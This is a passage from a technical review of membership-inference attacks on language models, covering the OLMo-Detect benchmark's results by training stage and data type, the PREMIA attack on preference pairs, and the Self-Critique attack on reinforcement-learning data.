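Shi and colleagues tested only attacks that use the target model alone, although comparison with the base model had greatly improved the detection of fine-tuning data. The developers of OLMo 2 also publish its earlier versions, so an attacker could make such comparisons. The scores may therefore underestimate what an attacker could detect, especially in post-training.

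### Curated mathematics

Most of the difference between stages comes from a few mathematics datasets. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MATH is a set of competition problems. OLMo 2's developers used GSM8K's training problems in mid-training and the training problems from both datasets in reinforcement learning. The table shows average AUCs for the eight attacks that Shi and colleagues call effective, meaning they scored at least 0.60 overall. The last column lists other stages in which the model may have seen the same or closely related text.

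| Source | Stage | Copies per member | AUC | Possible other exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pre-training | 9.0 | 0.62 | none known |
| Academic papers | Pre-training | 1.1 | 0.50 | mid-training |
| Mathematical web pages | Pre-training | 1.0 | 0.57 | none known |
| Python code | Pre-training | 1.0 | 0.59 | none known |
| Java code | Pre-training | 1.0 | 0.64 | none known |
| GSM8K | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.88 | post-training |
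| Mathematics forum | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.61 | none known |
| Programming forum | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.61 | none known |
| Multilingual example answers | Post-training | 2.1 | 0.59 | preference training |
| Chatbot example answers | Post-training | 2.0 | 0.62 | preference training |
| Preference pairs | Post-training | 1.1 | 0.50 | none known |
| GSM8K with worked examples | Post-training | 1.25 | 0.90 | mid-training |
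| MATH with worked examples | Post-training | 1.5 | 0.74 | mid-training, example answers |

Shi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.86 for the three curated sets and 0.59 for everything else. Without the curated sets, the gap between the most and least detectable stages shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06. Mathematical content alone doesn't explain the difference, because mathematical web pages and forum posts were about as hard to detect as other text. They conclude that the type of data determines detectability, and that the apparent effect of stage comes mostly from the types of data each stage contains.

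Their statistical test is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. All eight attacks did better on curated mathematics, which gives the smallest p-value this test can produce with eight attacks. But the attacks are closely related, and the three sets come from only two datasets. The test cannot show whether a third mathematics dataset would be equally detectable.

### Separating data type from stage

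GSM8K and the forum posts provide the best evidence that the type of data matters. The developers added both in mid-training and repeated them by the same amounts, but the AUC was 0.88 for GSM8K and 0.61 for the forum posts. By the formula for the loss attack, the shift relative to the spread between texts was about four times as large for GSM8K. GSM8K problems are short and similar in form, which may reduce the spread.

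The shift may be larger because the model also trained on altered copies of the members, which the table's copy counts miss. The developers' mid-training data also included MetaMath, a collection of rewritten GSM8K and MATH training problems. Their example answers included 50,000 items from OpenMathInstruct 2, another dataset built from those two training sets. The non-members came from the datasets' test problems, which have no comparable set of rewritten versions. Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies add to memorization, so a count of exact copies underestimates how much the model trained on the members. Shi and colleagues show that the number of exact copies does not explain detectability, since web pages had nine copies and an AUC of only 0.62. They did not test whether altered copies explain it.

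The reinforcement-learning results are even harder to attribute to one stage. In both mid-training and reinforcement learning, the members were GSM8K's training problems and the non-members were its test problems. The count of 1.25 copies evidently covers only the version that puts eight worked examples before each problem, because every model had already trained on the problems at least once in mid-training. Texts in that version average about 840 tokens, while a GSM8K problem with its solution averages about 210, so most of each text is identical for members and non-members.

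Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the answers the model writes and doesn't train it to predict the wording of the problem. The plain loss attack's AUC of 0.96 on this version of GSM8K is therefore more likely to reflect mid-training, when the model learned to predict the problems as text. If so, two of the three curated sets largely measure the same exposure.

A few sources seem to have been used in only one stage. The web pages in the benchmark scored below the cut-off for reuse in mid-training, and the developers used the forum posts only in mid-training. Among these sources, the closest comparison of similar text across stages is between mathematical web pages from pre-training (AUC 0.57) and mathematics forum posts from mid-training (AUC 0.61). The difference is small, and the forum posts also had more copies and entered the model later, when less training remained to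 overwrite them.

OLMo-Detect shows that some data is much easier to detect than other data from the same stage. It cannot show that the stage has no effect, because no type of text is used at every stage with the same number of repetitions. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning similar documents to pre-training, mid-training, post-training or none of them.

The findings held only partly on other models. On Olmo 3, five of the best attacks had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K. On three models outside the OLMo family, web pages and mathematical web pages remained hard to detect, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64. High scores for curated mathematics have therefore appeared only in models from one developer, and both generations of those models trained on GSM8K in mid-training.

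### Model size and repeated passes

The average AUC of the 15 attacks that need no labels rose with model size, from 0.56 at 1 billion weights to 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61 for the three larger models. For the effective attacks alone, the average rose from 0.61 at 1 billion weights to 0.68 at 13 billion and 0.69 at 32 billion. Most of this increase came from mid-training data. The zlib method's AUC on GSM8K was 0.76, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.99 from the smallest model to the largest, while its AUC on pre-training data rose only from 0.57 to 0.61.

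The mid-training also differed between model sizes. The developers trained the smallest model on one pass over the mid-training mathematics. For the 7-billion-weight model, they trained three versions on one pass each and averaged their weights. For the two largest models, they averaged four versions, three trained on two passes and one on four. The AUC levelled off between 13 and 32 billion weights, where the number of passes was also the same.

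This accounts for the six copies in the table. If every pass in every averaged version counts, the four models trained on each GSM8K problem 1, 3, 10 and 10 times, an average of 6. No single version trained on a problem six times in mid-training. The rise from 0.76 to 0.89 occurred with one pass per version, so greater size may have helped, but the rise to 0.99 coincided with more repetition. The controlled pre-training experiments by Hayes and colleagues are better evidence of the effect of size alone.

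### When the sets do not match

Shi and colleagues measured the value of matching by replacing the members in seven sources with random texts from the same training data, leaving the non-members unchanged. After the replacement, the members among mathematical web pages dated from 2011 on average, and the non-members from 2019.

On those pages, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29 and that of the zlib method fell by 0.31, although the model was the same. The largest change for any attack was 0.42, and no attack was stable across all seven sources. Mismatched sets can therefore hide a working attack, make a useless one look good, or reverse the ranking of two attacks.

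The zlib method's gap between pre-training and mid-training was 0.19, smaller than the change that mismatched members alone could produce.

### Preference pairs

A preference example has three parts: a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared two ways of training on such examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which the OLMo 2 developers used, the model trains on the stored answers themselves. The loss for each pair is

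−log σ(β · [log r(y⁺) − log r(y⁻)]),

where r(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training divided by its probability under the model before preference training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Training lowers this loss by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The other method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then generates its own answers and learns from the reward model's scores, so it never trains directly on the stored pairs.

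Feng and colleagues designed an attack called PREMIA for this kind of data. The attacker needs the probabilities of both answers under the target and under a reference model, ideally the version from before preference training. The score for the whole example is

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻).

If training made the chosen answer 1.8 times as probable and the rejected one 0.6 times as probable, the score is 1.2. For an unseen pair with ratios of 1.2 and 1.1, the score is 0.1.

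On Mistral-7B, PREMIA reached an AUC of 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO, using forum questions with a more popular and a less popular answer. The AUC was 0.55 before preference training, so existing differences between member and non-member texts explain little of the DPO result. The PPO model's answers received a higher average reward than the DPO model's, so its lower AUC does not simply reflect less learning. These tests targeted only the language model, and an attacker with access to the reward model might find more.

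Leakage also depended on the task. On pairs of film reviews, where the model only had to prefer the positive one, PREMIA's AUC on the DPO version of Mistral-7B was 0.56. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.93 on forum answers but fell from 0.77 to 0.69 on film reviews. Feng and colleagues suggest that large models generalize well enough on the easy film-review task to depend little on individual examples.

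Attacks on preference pairs averaged 0.50 in OLMo-Detect, compared with PREMIA's 0.93, but none of the OLMo-Detect attacks compares the two answers or uses the earlier model as a reference. In Feng and colleagues' own tests on forum answers, plain loss had an AUC of 0.58 on the chosen answers, while PREMIA reached 0.80. The near-chance result on OLMo 2 therefore does not show that its preference data is safe. Plain loss scored below chance on OLMo 2, at 0.42, possibly because DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers or because the non-members were newly generated.

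### Answers the model writes itself

Reinforcement learning data may not include solutions for the model to reproduce, in which case an attacker has no fixed answer on which training should have lowered the loss.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. They expected a model to settle into one line of reasoning on problems for which it had received rewards, and to find it harder to change course on those problems. Their attack, Self-Critique, works as follows:

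1. Have the model solve the problem, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. Show the model its solution and ask for one that follows a different line of reasoning.
3. For every token in both solutions, compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and larger when several tokens are plausible.
4. Treat each solution's entropies as a vector, adding zeros to the shorter one, and compute the cosine similarity of the two.
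5. Multiply by the shorter length divided by the longer. A high result points to a member.

For example, suppose the tokens in the first solution have entropies of 1.0, 0 and 0.5. If those in the second have 0.8, 0 and 0.6, the score is 0.98. If the second solution instead has four tokens with entropies of 0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is about 0.06. Real solutions contain hundreds of tokens or more. The attacker doesn't need the full list of probabilities, since using only the three most probable tokens at each position lowered the AUC by less than 0.02.

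Tao and colleagues added some competition mathematics problems and logic puzzles to reinforcement-learning data and kept similar ones out. The Self-Critique attack averaged an AUC of 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model, both with 7 billion weights. Attacks based on loss or Min-K% averaged between 0.42 and 0.53. The test sets had only 15 members and 15 non-members for each mathematics competition, and 50 of each for each type of puzzle. With 15 of each, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

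They also tested a model that had probably seen GSM8K in pre-training, after adding half of the benchmark's test problems to the reinforcement-learning data. Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.59 on the whole set. It reached 0.88 on the tenth of the problems with the weakest signs of earlier exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth. Earlier training on a problem apparently makes the effect of reinforcement learning harder to detect.

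This may be why Self-Critique failed on OLMo 2. Its AUC was 0.46 on the reinforcement-learning problems and 0.48 on the preference pairs. On GSM8K it fell to 0.35 for the largest model, which had been trained on these problems repeatedly in mid-training. The eight worked examples before each problem could also have led the model to answer members and non-members in the same style. Shi and colleagues did not test these explanations. Running Self-Critique and the loss attack on the version of OLMo 2 from just before reinforcement learning would show how much that stage added to each score.
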